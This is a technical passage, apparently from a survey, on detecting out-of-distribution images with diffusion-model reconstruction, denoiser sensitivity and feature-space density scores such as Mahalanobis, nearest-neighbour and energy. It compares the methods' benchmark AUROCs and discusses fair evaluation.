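A reading of 20 has an error of 1 and a reading of 27 has an error of 13.25, so a threshold on the error would catch the hot reading. But the error ranks readings exactly as the likelihood does, so thresholding it leads to the same mistakes. For example, when a fault reduces the standard deviation from 2 to 1.6, the average error falls from 2 to 1.64.

Reconstruction error and likelihood are also related for images, because a suitably weighted sum of denoising errors bounds the negative log-likelihood. The likelihood paradox therefore probably affects reconstruction error to some extent.

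### Reconstructing the input

DDPM-OOD (2023) adds noise to the image at several levels, has the model denoise each version, and compares the results with the original. A large difference marks the image as OOD. With very little noise, the model restores almost any image, and with very heavy noise it generates a different image even when the input was ID. Using several levels avoids relying on a single one.

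LMD (2023) instead masks part of the image, has the model fill the gap, and compares the result with the original. A model trained on faces should restore a covered cheek fairly well, but it may fill in the missing half of a house number with something quite different. The method repeats the process many times per image.

Both methods assume that the model reconstructs ID images more accurately than OOD ones. Javid and colleagues tested this assumption in its simplest form, using the squared error after a single denoising step. With SVHN as the ID data, the AUROC was at least 0.993 against all three other datasets. With SVHN as the OOD data, it was 0.148 when CIFAR-10 was the ID data and 0.122 when CIFAR-100 was. Like the likelihood, this score works for some dataset pairs but fails badly when the ID and OOD datasets are swapped.

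### Why OOD inputs can be easier to reconstruct

Javid and colleagues explain the failure with an example in which the ID data lie on two parallel sheets and the OOD data lie on the plane halfway between them. Only the position between the sheets matters, so we can reduce the example to one number. ID inputs are −1 or 1 with equal probability, and every OOD input is 0. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and α_t is 1, the ideal denoiser is

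D(x_t) = tanh(x_t/σ²)

With heavy noise, a noisy value of 0.3 could easily have started as −1 or as 1. The denoiser averages the two and outputs a value close to 0, so it reconstructs every OOD input more accurately than any ID input.

| Noise σ | Error, ID | Error, OOD | Remaining variance, ID | Remaining variance, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
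| 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The reconstruction error ranks the groups correctly at σ = 0.5 and incorrectly at 1 and 2. The "remaining variance" is the variance, under the ID distribution, of the clean values that could have produced the noisy one. It is higher for OOD inputs at every noise level because they start at the point where the two explanations are equally plausible.

The general result splits the gap in reconstruction error into two parts. Let p be the ID distribution and q the OOD one, and let V_p and V_q be the average errors that each distribution's own ideal denoiser makes on its own data. Then

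error(OOD) − error(ID) = V_q − V_p + (β_t⁴/α_t²) E_q ‖∇ log p_t − ∇ log q_t‖²

The last term is the penalty for using the wrong denoiser on the OOD data, and it can't be negative. V_q − V_p is negative when the OOD data are easier to denoise. At σ = 1 in the example, the OOD value never varies, so V_q is 0. V_p is 0.45 and the penalty is 0.39, so the gap is −0.06. The formula has the same structure as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's formula for the likelihood, with ease of denoising in place of entropy and the penalty in place of the divergence.

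Javid and colleagues checked this on images by using a second denoiser, trained on SVHN, to estimate both parts. With CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the penalty offset only 18% to 51% of the advantage SVHN gets from being easier to denoise, depending on the noise level.

This result contradicts *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which claims that its analysis "guarantees that OOD denoising error is systematically larger in expectation". The paper proves that the denoiser made for a dataset has lower error on that dataset than any other denoiser. A detector, however, compares one denoiser's errors on two datasets, and either error can be larger. Shoushtari also co-wrote the paper that introduced the decomposition.

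### The path, the curvature and the symmetry

Other detectors score an image without reconstructing it. DiffPath (2024) follows the probability flow equation from the image to noise, typically in ten steps, and records how large the network's noise prediction is and how quickly it changes along the way. These quantities can be higher or lower for OOD images than for ID images, so the detector has to learn from ID data which values are normal.

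DiffPath also uses the same diffusion model, trained on CelebA, for every ID dataset. Its score therefore depends on how a model of faces behaves on the ID images, and that model may not have been trained on any of them. It may even have been trained on the OOD dataset, as when SVHN is the ID dataset and CelebA is the OOD one.

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, compare the slope of the log-density with its curvature.

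T(x) = ‖∇ log p(x)‖² / ( −Tr ∇² log p(x) )

The numerator and the denominator have the same average over the ID distribution. For a Gaussian with d dimensions, mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the ratio is ‖x‖²/(dσ²). With 3,072 dimensions, it is close to 1 for nearly every sample but 0 at the origin, the densest point. The ratio can therefore be used to test typicality without computing a likelihood. SCOPED computes the ratio at two noise levels, estimating the trace with one random vector as in the likelihood calculation, and fits a kernel density estimate to the ratios of ID images. The final score comes from the noise level at which the input looks more anomalous.

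GEPC uses symmetry. If mirror images are equally common in the training data, then mirroring a noisy image, denoising it and mirroring it back should give the same result as denoising it directly. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *GEPC*, measure how far the network departs from this. For a transformation P and the network's gradient estimate s, the discrepancy is

R = ‖ P⁻¹ s(P x_t, t) − s(x_t, t) ‖²

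Rouzoumka and colleagues divide the discrepancy by the average size of s and average the result over seven transformations: leaving the image unchanged, two flips, two rotations and two one-pixel shifts. The discrepancy also forms a map of the image. On radar images of the sea, it was concentrated on ships and their wakes, although the model had been trained on ordinary photographs. They warn that the method may do worse on data with a strong natural orientation.

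### From remaining uncertainty to inner features

EigenScore uses the remaining variance described in the two-sheet example. For an image, this variance is a covariance matrix, which can be calculated from the denoiser's derivatives using Miyasawa's identity.

Cov[x | x_t] = (β_t²/α_t) ∂D(x_t)/∂x_t

If a small change in the noisy image changes the output a lot, the model is undecided between clean images that differ in that direction. The matrix has 3,072 rows and columns for a CIFAR-10 image, but the detector needs only its largest eigenvalues, the variances in the directions of greatest uncertainty. EigenScore finds them without building the matrix:

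1. Add noise to the image and pick three random directions.
2. Shift the noisy image slightly along each direction and against it, denoise both versions and take the difference.
3. Use the differences as the new directions, keep them at right angles to each other, and repeat until they settle.
4. Add up the three eigenvalues, average over repeated noise draws, standardize the result with ID training images, and sum over noise levels.

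In tests with the same noise levels, EigenScore had an average AUROC of 0.834, while the denoising error had 0.652. But the remaining variance can also fail to separate OOD inputs from ID ones. In the temperature example, the denoiser halves every deviation from 20 degrees. The remaining variance is therefore 4 × 1/2 = 2 for every reading, so EigenScore couldn't distinguish 27 degrees from 20. The method needs ID data with several separate possibilities that the denoiser can confuse, which photographs of different classes presumably provide.

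DUO (2026), by Javid and colleagues, combines reconstruction error with a similar measure of sensitivity, but takes the sensitivity from an inner layer of the network because later layers can cancel a response before it reaches the output. Sensitivity can also separate ID from OOD inputs when the layer's values can't. For example, suppose a feature equals x for ID inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 2(x − 2) for OOD inputs spread evenly between 2 and 2.5. Its values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for both groups, but its slope is 1 for every ID input and 2 for every OOD input, so the slope separates them perfectly.

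DUO nudges the noisy image both ways along 32 random directions, records the changes in the chosen layer, and adds up the three largest eigenvalues of their covariance. With three noise levels, this takes 192 function evaluations, and the reconstruction error takes five more. The final score is

γ × reconstruction + (1 − γ) × sensitivity

after both parts have been standardized on ID images. DUO chooses the layer without OOD data by rotating and flipping ID images and finding the layer whose sensitivity best separates them from the originals. It keeps the noise levels at which sensitivity varies least between ID images. The altered images also determine γ, which is 0.21 for CIFAR-10 and 0.51 for CelebA.

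The theory behind this is incomplete because Miyasawa's identity applies to the output of an ideal denoiser, not to an inner layer of a trained one. Javid and colleagues therefore choose the layer by experiment, and middle layers generally did better than the output on the pairs they examined.

### Results on twelve dataset pairs

In the main comparison in Javid and colleagues' paper, each of four datasets serves in turn as the ID data, with the other three as OOD data. All images are 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives AUROCs.

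| ID data | OOD data | Likelihood | DDPM-OOD | LMD | DiffPath | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.507 | 0.922 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 0.671 | 0.928 | 0.848 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.753 | 0.992 | 0.950 | 0.964 | 0.888 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.558 | 0.618 | 0.601 | 0.554 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.545 | 0.944 | 0.821 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.986 |
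| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.599 | 0.642 | 0.834 | 0.885 | 0.873 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.480 | 0.462 | 0.569 | 0.475 | 0.642 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.484 | 0.496 | 0.595 | 0.887 | 0.427 | 0.544 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.481 | 0.870 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.661 | 0.839 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.635 | 0.963 | 0.780 | 0.919 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.660 | 0.972 | 0.749 | 0.941 | 0.982 | 0.994 |
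| SVHN | CelebA | 0.636 | 0.996 | 0.872 | 0.328 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Average | | 0.584 | 0.817 | 0.771 | 0.784 | 0.838 | 0.897 |

Correcting the diffusion likelihood for complexity gave an average of 0.576, no better than the uncorrected likelihood. Three older corrections, applied to Glow, scored similarly to one another, with 0.693 for density of states, 0.698 for WAIC and 0.701 for typicality. SCOPED averaged 0.756 and GEPC 0.784.

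DUO's average varies widely between ID datasets. It is 1.000 for CelebA, 0.995 for SVHN and 0.911 for CIFAR-10, but only 0.680 for CIFAR-100. The biggest advance is on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a near-OOD pair on which DDPM-OOD, LMD and DiffPath are only a little better than guessing. EigenScore and DUO are effectively tied on that pair, because an AUROC of 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.01 when each test uses only 500 ID and 500 OOD images.

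With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CelebA as the OOD data, DUO does worse than its reconstruction error alone, which has an AUROC of 0.697. The sensitivity has an AUROC of 0.501 but gets about two thirds of the weight in DUO. CIFAR-100 also includes classes for men, women and children, so a model trained on it has already seen people. DiffPath does best on this pair, at 0.887, but its model was trained on the OOD dataset. DiffPath's worst result, 0.328, also comes from a model trained on the OOD dataset, with SVHN as the ID data.

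DUO also did well on larger images. With human faces at 256 by 256 pixels as the ID data, its AUROC was 0.999 against animal faces, while EigenScore's was 0.532. With ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, DUO reached 0.952 against SVHN and 0.813 against textures. DDPM-OOD reached only 0.208 against SVHN, so reconstruction can fail on larger images too.

Some high scores probably reflect how the images were prepared. DiffPath's AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from TinyImageNet, a set of everyday photographs, is 0.993, but it falls to 0.554 for CIFAR-100. This is most likely because TinyImageNet's images had to be shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the size CIFAR-100's images already are.

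DUO had trouble detecting OOD data that closely resemble part of the ID data. In a small test on simulated robots, the ID data were recordings from the whole training history of a half-trained controller, and the OOD data came from the half-trained controller alone. DUO's AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58. A perfect density model might do no better, since these movements are ordinary under the ID distribution.

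### How far the ranking depends on the test

Tuning on OOD examples can change the results as much as switching to a new method. Shoushtari and colleagues report an average of 0.869 for EigenScore on the same twelve pairs, but they chose the noise levels separately for each pair, using 500 OOD validation images. With fixed settings, their average is 0.834, close to the 0.838 in the table. DUO rises from 0.897 to 0.920 when images from one other OOD dataset guide the choice of layer and noise levels. Barkley and colleagues find a larger effect for SCOPED, whose average over nine pairs rises from 0.884 with one fixed noise level to 0.944 with the best level for each pair. They add that DiffPath's settings were tuned on OOD benchmarks.

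Rouzoumka and colleagues give a second set of results, for nine of the twelve pairs, in which the older methods rank quite differently. The last column below shows the average of Javid and colleagues' results over the same nine pairs, which exclude those with CIFAR-100 as the ID data.

| Detector | Rouzoumka and colleagues | Javid and colleagues, same pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of a diffusion model | 0.652 | 0.618 |
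| DDPM-OOD | 0.742 | 0.886 |
| LMD | 0.868 | 0.816 |
| SCOPED | 0.892 | 0.803 |
| GEPC | 0.908 | 0.856 |
| DiffPath | 0.918 | 0.813 |
| Density of states | 0.928 | 0.726 |

Between the two sets of results, DDPM-OOD goes from the weakest of the five denoising detectors to the strongest, while density of states, which corrects Glow's likelihood, drops from the top of the table to below all five. At least for the older methods, whether denoising behaviour is a better signal than a corrected likelihood therefore depends on whose measurements you use. EigenScore and DUO average 0.925 and 0.969 on these nine pairs, but neither appears in the other set of results.

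Different diffusion models probably explain part of the disagreement, although it isn't clear which models produced which numbers. Rouzoumka and colleagues took most of their figures from earlier papers but describe all the diffusion results as coming from one model trained on CelebA. That can't be true of the plain likelihood results. With a single model, swapping the ID and OOD datasets would change the AUROC of 0.574 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA to 0.426, but their table lists 0.814 for the swapped pair.

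The two sets of results also differ on how badly the likelihood fails. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Rouzoumka and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.091 for a diffusion model's likelihood, while Javid and colleagues list 0.545. The lower figure is close to the results for Glow and flow matching, so diffusion models seem to show the full likelihood paradox, and the 0.545 may be specific to one implementation.

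*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that generative models, including diffusion models, are poorly suited to principled OOD detection. The two-sheet example supports part of that argument by showing that even an ideal denoiser can reconstruct OOD inputs better than ID ones. DUO's results show that a second signal can often compensate for this, but DUO sets its weights using rotated and flipped ID images, and real OOD inputs may not affect the network in the same way.

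## Modelling features from a trained network instead of raw inputs

A pixel model's likelihood depends more on local smoothness than on what an image shows, so a developer can fit the density to features instead. An encoder, usually a network already trained for another purpose, turns each input x into a feature vector z = E(x), typically the values in its last layer before the class scores. The developer runs the ID training images through the encoder without changing it, fits a density p(z) to the resulting vectors and sets a threshold on held-out ID images as usual.

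Modelling features takes little compute because feature vectors are short. DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained on 142 million images without labels, reduces a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels from 150,528 numbers to 768. The covariance matrix of a Gaussian then has about 295,000 free entries instead of 11 billion. A product that already runs the encoder needs no extra computation to get the features.

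Features also reflect meaning better than pixels do. Ding and colleagues point out that moving an object sideways can greatly change an image's pixels without changing its content, so images cluster in pixel space by colour, brightness and texture. A network that recognizes objects well must respond similarly to many such variations. When they trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pixels, it gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photographs. When they instead trained one on features of the same photographs, taken from a ResNet-18 classifier, the house numbers received the lower likelihood.

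The density p(z) does not estimate p(x), because many images can share one feature vector. The encoder also can't add information to the image. Any detector that works on z can be used on x by running the encoder first, so the best possible detector on pixels is at least as good as the best possible detector on features. Features help because simple scores come much closer to the best possible performance when computed on features than on pixels.

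### The Mahalanobis score as a Gaussian density

The standard feature-space detector, which Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, credit to Lee and colleagues (2018), models the features of each class c as a Gaussian. Each class has its own mean μ_c, but all classes share one covariance matrix Σ. The log-density of a feature vector under class c is

log p(z|c) = −½ (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) − ½ log det(2πΣ)

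The second term is the same for every input and every class, so it can't change the ranking. The product in the first term is the squared Mahalanobis distance from z to the class mean. The class with the highest density is the one at the smallest distance, which gives the score

score(z) = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

If the C classes are equally common, the density of the ID data as a whole is the average of the class densities. Its logarithm at z is never higher than the log-density under the class that gives z the highest density, and at most ln C lower. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, ln C is about 6.9 nats, so a threshold on the Mahalanobis score is nearly a threshold on log p(z).

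The inverse covariance scales each deviation relative to the usual spread in its direction. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. A deviation of 1 adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first feature and 100 in the second. If the ID data barely vary in some direction, the covariance matrix is hard to invert accurately, so *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) adds 0.00001 to each diagonal entry.

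How well the score works depends on how close the features are to Gaussian. Müller and Hein compared two ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet. SwinV2 is the more accurate classifier, at 87.1% against 84.5% for a vision transformer (ViT), but its FPR95 was worse, at 0.58 against 0.31. In a Gaussian with about a thousand dimensions, the vectors of one class should all have nearly the same length. SwinV2's feature vectors vary widely in length within and between classes, and inputs with short vectors score as normal regardless of what they show.

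Black and single-colour images often produce short feature vectors, so this detector, like pixel models, can mistake blank images for in-distribution ones. Müller and Hein divide every feature vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians. On NINCO, SwinV2's FPR95 fell to 0.31. The average FPR95 over 44 classifiers and five OOD datasets fell from 0.425 to 0.349, with improvements for all but three classifiers. They also ran 17 tests with simple synthetic images, counting a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of its images. With SwinV2, the detector failed ten tests before the change and none after it.

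Giving every class its own covariance matrix would make the mixture more flexible, but each matrix for SwinV2's 1,024 features has about 525,000 free entries, and ImageNet offers only about 1,300 training images per class to estimate them. Müller and Hein note that attempts to use such mixtures on ImageNet without changing the encoder's training have so far failed. The relative Mahalanobis score adds one more Gaussian, fitted to all classes together, and subtracts the distance under it from each class distance, which is the feature-space version of dividing by a background model.

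### Nearest-neighbour distance as a density estimate

Another score is the distance r from an input's feature vector z to its k-th nearest training vector. The ball of radius r around z contains k of the n training vectors, which suggests that it holds about k/n of the probability. Its volume is Vr^d, where d is the number of dimensions and V is the volume of a ball of radius 1, so the estimated density at z is k/(nVr^d).

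p̂(z) = k / (n V rᵈ)

log p̂(z) = −d log r + constant

Ranking inputs by distance therefore gives the same order as ranking them by this density estimate. The estimate is very crude, since with 768 features, increasing r by 10% lowers the log-density by 73 nats. But a detector that uses only the order doesn't need exact values.

The method needs no training, but it has to store the training vectors and search them for every input. The vectors for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, with 768 features each, take up nearly 4 gigabytes. The user also has to choose k. Ding and colleagues tried ten values between 1 and 5,000 and found that 50 worked best, but they warn that the right value may change with the dataset or the encoder.

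### The energy score and the joint energy model

The energy score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of a classifier's logits f_y(x), the raw scores for each class y. A low value marks an input as OOD.

score(x) = log Σ_y exp f_y(x)

To see the connection with density, treat the classifier as an energy-based model, an idea that Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, traces to Grathwohl and colleagues (2020). Define a joint density of inputs and labels by

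p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

where Z is an unknown constant. Dividing by the total over all classes cancels Z and gives the ordinary softmax probabilities p(y|x), so every classifier fits this definition. Adding up over the classes gives

log p(x) = log Σ_y exp f_y(x) − log Z

The energy score is therefore an unnormalized log-density, but ordinary training doesn't make it a good one, because the classification loss depends only on the class probabilities, and these don't determine the density. For example, logits of 5 and 1 give the first class a probability of 98.2%, and so do logits of 105 and 101, but the energy score is 100 higher for the second pair.

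A joint energy model removes this freedom by training on both terms of

log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

The first term is ordinary classification. The second brings back the sampling that makes energy-based models hard to train.

The Gaussian model of features shows what an ordinary classifier leaves out. If π_c is the share of class c, multiplying out the squared distances gives

log p(z) = log Σ_c exp(w_cᵀz + b_c) − ½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + constant

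where w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = log π_c − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c. The first term is the energy score of a linear classifier on the features, the one that Bayes' rule yields. The second term is the same for every class, so a classifier can do without it, but it is what makes the density fall far from the data.

Take a single feature and two equally common classes with means of −2 and 2 and a variance of 1.

| Feature value | Energy score | Log-density |
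|---|---|---|
| 2 (centre of a class) | 1.31 | −1.61 |
| 0 (between the classes) | −2.00 | −2.92 |
| 6 (far outside) | 9.31 | −9.61 |

The energy score would flag the ambiguous input at 0 but rate the input at 6 as the most normal of the three. In practice, OOD inputs often have shorter feature vectors than ID inputs, which lowers their logits and helps the energy score detect them. But Müller and Hein show that this does not hold for every network.

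*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) calls the Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and energy scores proxy density estimators. The distinction between density-based and classifier-based detection is unclear for some of these scores. The Mahalanobis score is a density, but it normally uses a classifier's features and class labels. The energy score uses only a classifier's outputs, but it becomes a density estimate if the classifier is also trained to model p(x).

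### Flows and diffusion models on features

A neural density model can fit feature distributions that a Gaussian can't. Ding and colleagues train a diffusion model on the features of the ID images and compute log p(z) with the probability flow equation. With ImageNet as the ID data, training took about 12 minutes on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and the model scored 1,500 feature vectors a second.

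Some of these models are slower. Järve and colleagues needed about 200 minutes on an older V100 card to train a diffusion model on CIFAR features, and 1,130 minutes for 200 classes of ImageNet. Fitting a single Gaussian took less than a minute on a laptop processor. *Flow Mismatching* (2026), which detects defects in product photographs, runs a flow-matching model on DINOv2 features. On an A100 processing one image at a time, the encoder alone handled 130 images a second, while the flow handled 12.6.

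Ding and colleagues tested their model on four OOD datasets with nine encoders. The table gives the average AUROC, and its last column is for a version of the model that also takes the classifier's predicted class as input. ViM, a strong competitor, combines the logits with a measure of how far the feature vector lies outside the main directions of ID variation. The last three encoders learned without labels, so they have no logits.

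| Encoder | Maximum softmax | Energy | ViM | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Diffusion | Diffusion with class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.894 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.925 | 0.952 | 0.964 |
| Swin | 0.876 | 0.878 | 0.941 | 0.922 | 0.922 | 0.916 | 0.920 |
| DeiT | 0.795 | 0.728 | 0.853 | 0.850 | 0.855 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
| RepVGG (convolutional) | 0.781 | 0.764 | 0.878 | 0.861 | 0.878 | 0.820 | 0.834 |
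| ResNet-50d (convolutional) | 0.780 | 0.711 | 0.892 | 0.883 | 0.897 | 0.832 | 0.841 |
| BiT (convolutional) | 0.773 | 0.785 | 0.909 | 0.866 | 0.852 | 0.817 | 0.828 |
| DINOv2 | – | – | – | – | 0.931 | 0.932 | – |
| DINO | – | – | – | – | 0.873 | 0.872 | – |
| MAE | – | – | – | – | 0.666 | 0.638 | – |

With the ViT, the diffusion model averages 95.18% without labels and 96.35% with them, against 96.23% for ViM and 89.40% for the maximum softmax probability. It leads ViM only when it uses labels, and then by 0.12 percentage points. Even the version without labels depends on them indirectly, because the ViT learned from labelled images. When no stage uses labels, the diffusion model's best result is 93.2%, with DINOv2, which is practically the same as for nearest neighbours.

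On convolutional encoders, diffusion still beats the maximum softmax probability, but even the version with classes trails ViM by 0.04 to 0.08. Ding and colleagues suggest that these features are harder to model because there are 2,048 or more of them, against 768 for the ViT, and because the networks' activation function cuts off negative values. The encoder's training evidently matters too, because DeiT has the same architecture and number of features as the ViT, but diffusion does 0.12 worse on it.

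The choice of encoder affects the result more than the choice of score. The diffusion score ranges from 0.638 to 0.952 across encoders, while the scores that use features differ by at most about 0.09 for any one encoder. The same pattern appears in a medical test with normal tissue as the ID data and tumours as the OOD data. The diffusion score reached 0.894 with an encoder trained on tissue images and 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs. Two other label-free scores came within about 0.01 of the diffusion score with each encoder.

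*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) suggests that the score matters even less as encoders improve. It compares two detectors that need no labels. One is a single Gaussian fitted to all the ID features. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features and computes the same ratio of slope to curvature as SCOPED. Training takes two minutes, and scoring one input takes 5.4 milliseconds on an RTX 4090.

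| ID data and OOD data | Encoder | Single Gaussian | ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200, two near-OOD sets | DINOv3, small | 0.707 | 0.614 |
| ImageNet-200, two near-OOD sets | DINOv3, large | 0.887 | 0.882 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | DINOv3, small | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | DINOv3, large | 0.970 | 0.969 |
| SST (film reviews), other text | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.939 | 0.764 |
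| SST (film reviews), other text | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.951 | 0.949 |

For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a plain Gaussian on DINOv3 features reached an AUROC of 0.970, while the best result Bhuyan lists for a diffusion model of pixels is EigenScore's 0.880. The Gaussian had an advantage because DINOv3 had already learned from a huge collection of other images. A larger encoder doesn't improve results on every pair of datasets. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the Gaussian's AUROC fell from 0.997 with the small DINOv3 to 0.983 with the large one.

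An encoder may also have seen the OOD classes during its own training. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21K whose classes fall outside the usual 1,000. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K are much better at detecting these images. All six of Ding and colleagues' supervised encoders had learned from ImageNet-21K, so this may have raised their scores in general, but it doesn't explain the differences between them.

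### Does a better fit detect better?

Two experiments from 2025 seem to contradict each other. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* fits the mixture behind the Mahalanobis score to ImageNet features from a ResNet-50, then deliberately worsens the fit by blending the covariance matrix with the identity matrix. As the likelihood of the ID data falls, the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rises at every step. Ding and colleagues trained many diffusion models on DINOv2 features, varying the number of layers, learning rate and training length. The models that assigned higher likelihood to held-out ID features (fewer bits per dimension) were better detectors.

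Blending the identity matrix into a Gaussian's covariance matrix changes how much each direction counts. Suppose the ID data have one broad feature with a standard deviation of 1 and a hundred narrow ones with a standard deviation of 0.1, all independent and Gaussian. The OOD inputs differ only by a shift of 3 in the broad feature. The exact density gives all 101 features equal weight relative to their spread, so random variation in the narrow ones hides most of the shift, and the AUROC is 0.67. Replacing the true covariance with the identity matrix makes the fit much worse, but the narrow features then hardly count and the AUROC rises to 0.97.

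The gain depends on which features shift. If the OOD inputs differ by 0.3 in one of the narrow features, which is also three standard deviations, the exact density again reaches 0.67, but the identity matrix reaches only about 0.54. Replacing the covariance with the identity matrix therefore assumes that OOD inputs differ in the directions where ID inputs already vary most.

In the same paper, keeping only the 32 to 256 combined features that worked best for a given OOD dataset raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 0.10 on average, which also supports this reading. But features chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so an operator who doesn't know which OOD inputs to expect can't choose the features in advance.

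In Ding and colleagues' experiment, a poor fit more likely meant that the network was too small or badly trained and had errors in every direction. Correcting such errors should usually help. But the two studies also used different encoders, and neither ran the other's experiment on its own features, so this explanation is untested.

Järve and colleagues conclude, as Ding and colleagues do, that better density estimators are better at detecting OOD data, but their results are mixed. On ResNet-18 features of CIFAR-10, a diffusion model averaged 0.873 on near-OOD data, against 0.692 for a single Gaussian. A Gaussian mixture can normally fit the data at least as closely as a single Gaussian, but it did worse in five of their six comparisons. On ImageNet-200, the diffusion model scored 0.522 on near-OOD data and the single Gaussian scored 0.709. They suspect that the diffusion model was too small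 or poorly tuned in the ImageNet-200 test.

A density model that fits the data perfectly can also be too detailed for OOD detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives the example of ID data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a model that captures the frequency of each breed assigns a typical dog a likelihood 100 times lower than a typical cat, which doesn't help detect other animals. Held-out likelihood is therefore a good way to catch a badly trained density model, but a weak basis for choosing between kinds of model.

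### What the encoder discards

The main weakness of this approach is that an encoder can give an OOD input the same features as an ID input, and then no score computed from those features can separate the two, however good the density model. This can happen with both kinds of shift. A classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks may give dogs nearly the same features as cats, and an encoder trained to ignore noise may give noisy images from a failing camera nearly the same features as clean ones.

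Bhuyan measured how much performance depends on the encoder by fitting a separate diffusion model to the features of each of three encoders, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The encoders were DINOv2, an ImageNet-style ResNet-50 and CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions. Each cell gives the AUROC of the diffusion density, then that of the nearest-neighbour score on the same encoder.

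| Encoder | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 / 0.930 | 0.841 / 0.911 | 0.907 / 0.921 |
| DINOv2 | 0.859 / 0.978 | 0.963 / 0.976 | 0.568 / 0.867 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 / 0.970 | 0.770 / 0.775 | 0.981 / 0.936 |

With the diffusion density as the detector, DINOv2 is excellent on new classes but close to chance on corrupted images, while ResNet-50 is the reverse. Bhuyan attributes DINOv2's failure to features that barely change when an image is corrupted. But nearest neighbours reached an AUROC of 0.867 with the same encoder, so its features must still contain a good deal of information about the corruption that the diffusion density didn't use.

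An operator can look for such blind spots without any OOD data. Bhuyan blurred ID images, added noise to them and recorded how far the average log-likelihood fell. The drop was 4,171 with ResNet-50 and 81 with DINOv2. The larger drop correctly suggested that ResNet-50 would detect corrupted images better. The test covers only the corruptions the operator tries.

Using several encoders reduces the risk. Bhuyan converts each model's log-likelihood into a quantile among held-out ID images and uses the lowest quantile as the image's score, so any one encoder is enough to flag it. The combination's AUROC was 0.951 on house numbers, 0.942 on CIFAR-100 and 0.963 on corrupted images. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, however, its AUROC on house numbers was only 0.806. The method requires three encoders with two diffusion models each.

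Raw pixels can work as well as features when small details matter. In *Flow Mismatching*, the model of DINOv2 features located some product defects more precisely than the same method applied to raw images, but it was no better at identifying which products were defective. For other uses, losing detail is an advantage. An operator who wants an alarm for new classes but not for poor lighting may prefer an encoder whose features barely change with the lighting.

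## Comparing density-based and classifier-based detectors

Density models and classifier scores often detect OOD inputs about equally well when they work on the same features, but published comparisons rarely use the same features for both. A study may compare a diffusion model trained on 50,000 unlabelled photographs with a detector built on a network pretrained on hundreds of millions of images. The difference in AUROC then reflects the training data as well as the method.

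### Keeping the comparison fair

A comparison tells you about the methods themselves only if it meets six conditions:

- Both detectors learn from the same ID data.
- Both start from the same pretrained network, or neither uses one.
- Both have the same access to labels and to example outliers. If the classifier has labels, one version of the density model should get them too, for example by fitting one density per class.
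- Nobody tunes either detector on the OOD datasets in the test.
- Near-OOD and far-OOD results appear separately, because an average can hide a detector that catches only the easy cases.
- The cost of training and scoring appears next to the accuracy.

The fourth condition is easy to break without noticing. Researchers often fit part of a detector on some images from an OOD dataset and test it on other images from the same dataset. The detector can't succeed by memorizing single images, but it may have learned to recognize that dataset. Lee and Kang (*Dataset identity, not novelty*, 2026) measured this effect by fitting each detector twice, once on half of the OOD dataset that supplied the test images and once only on other OOD datasets.

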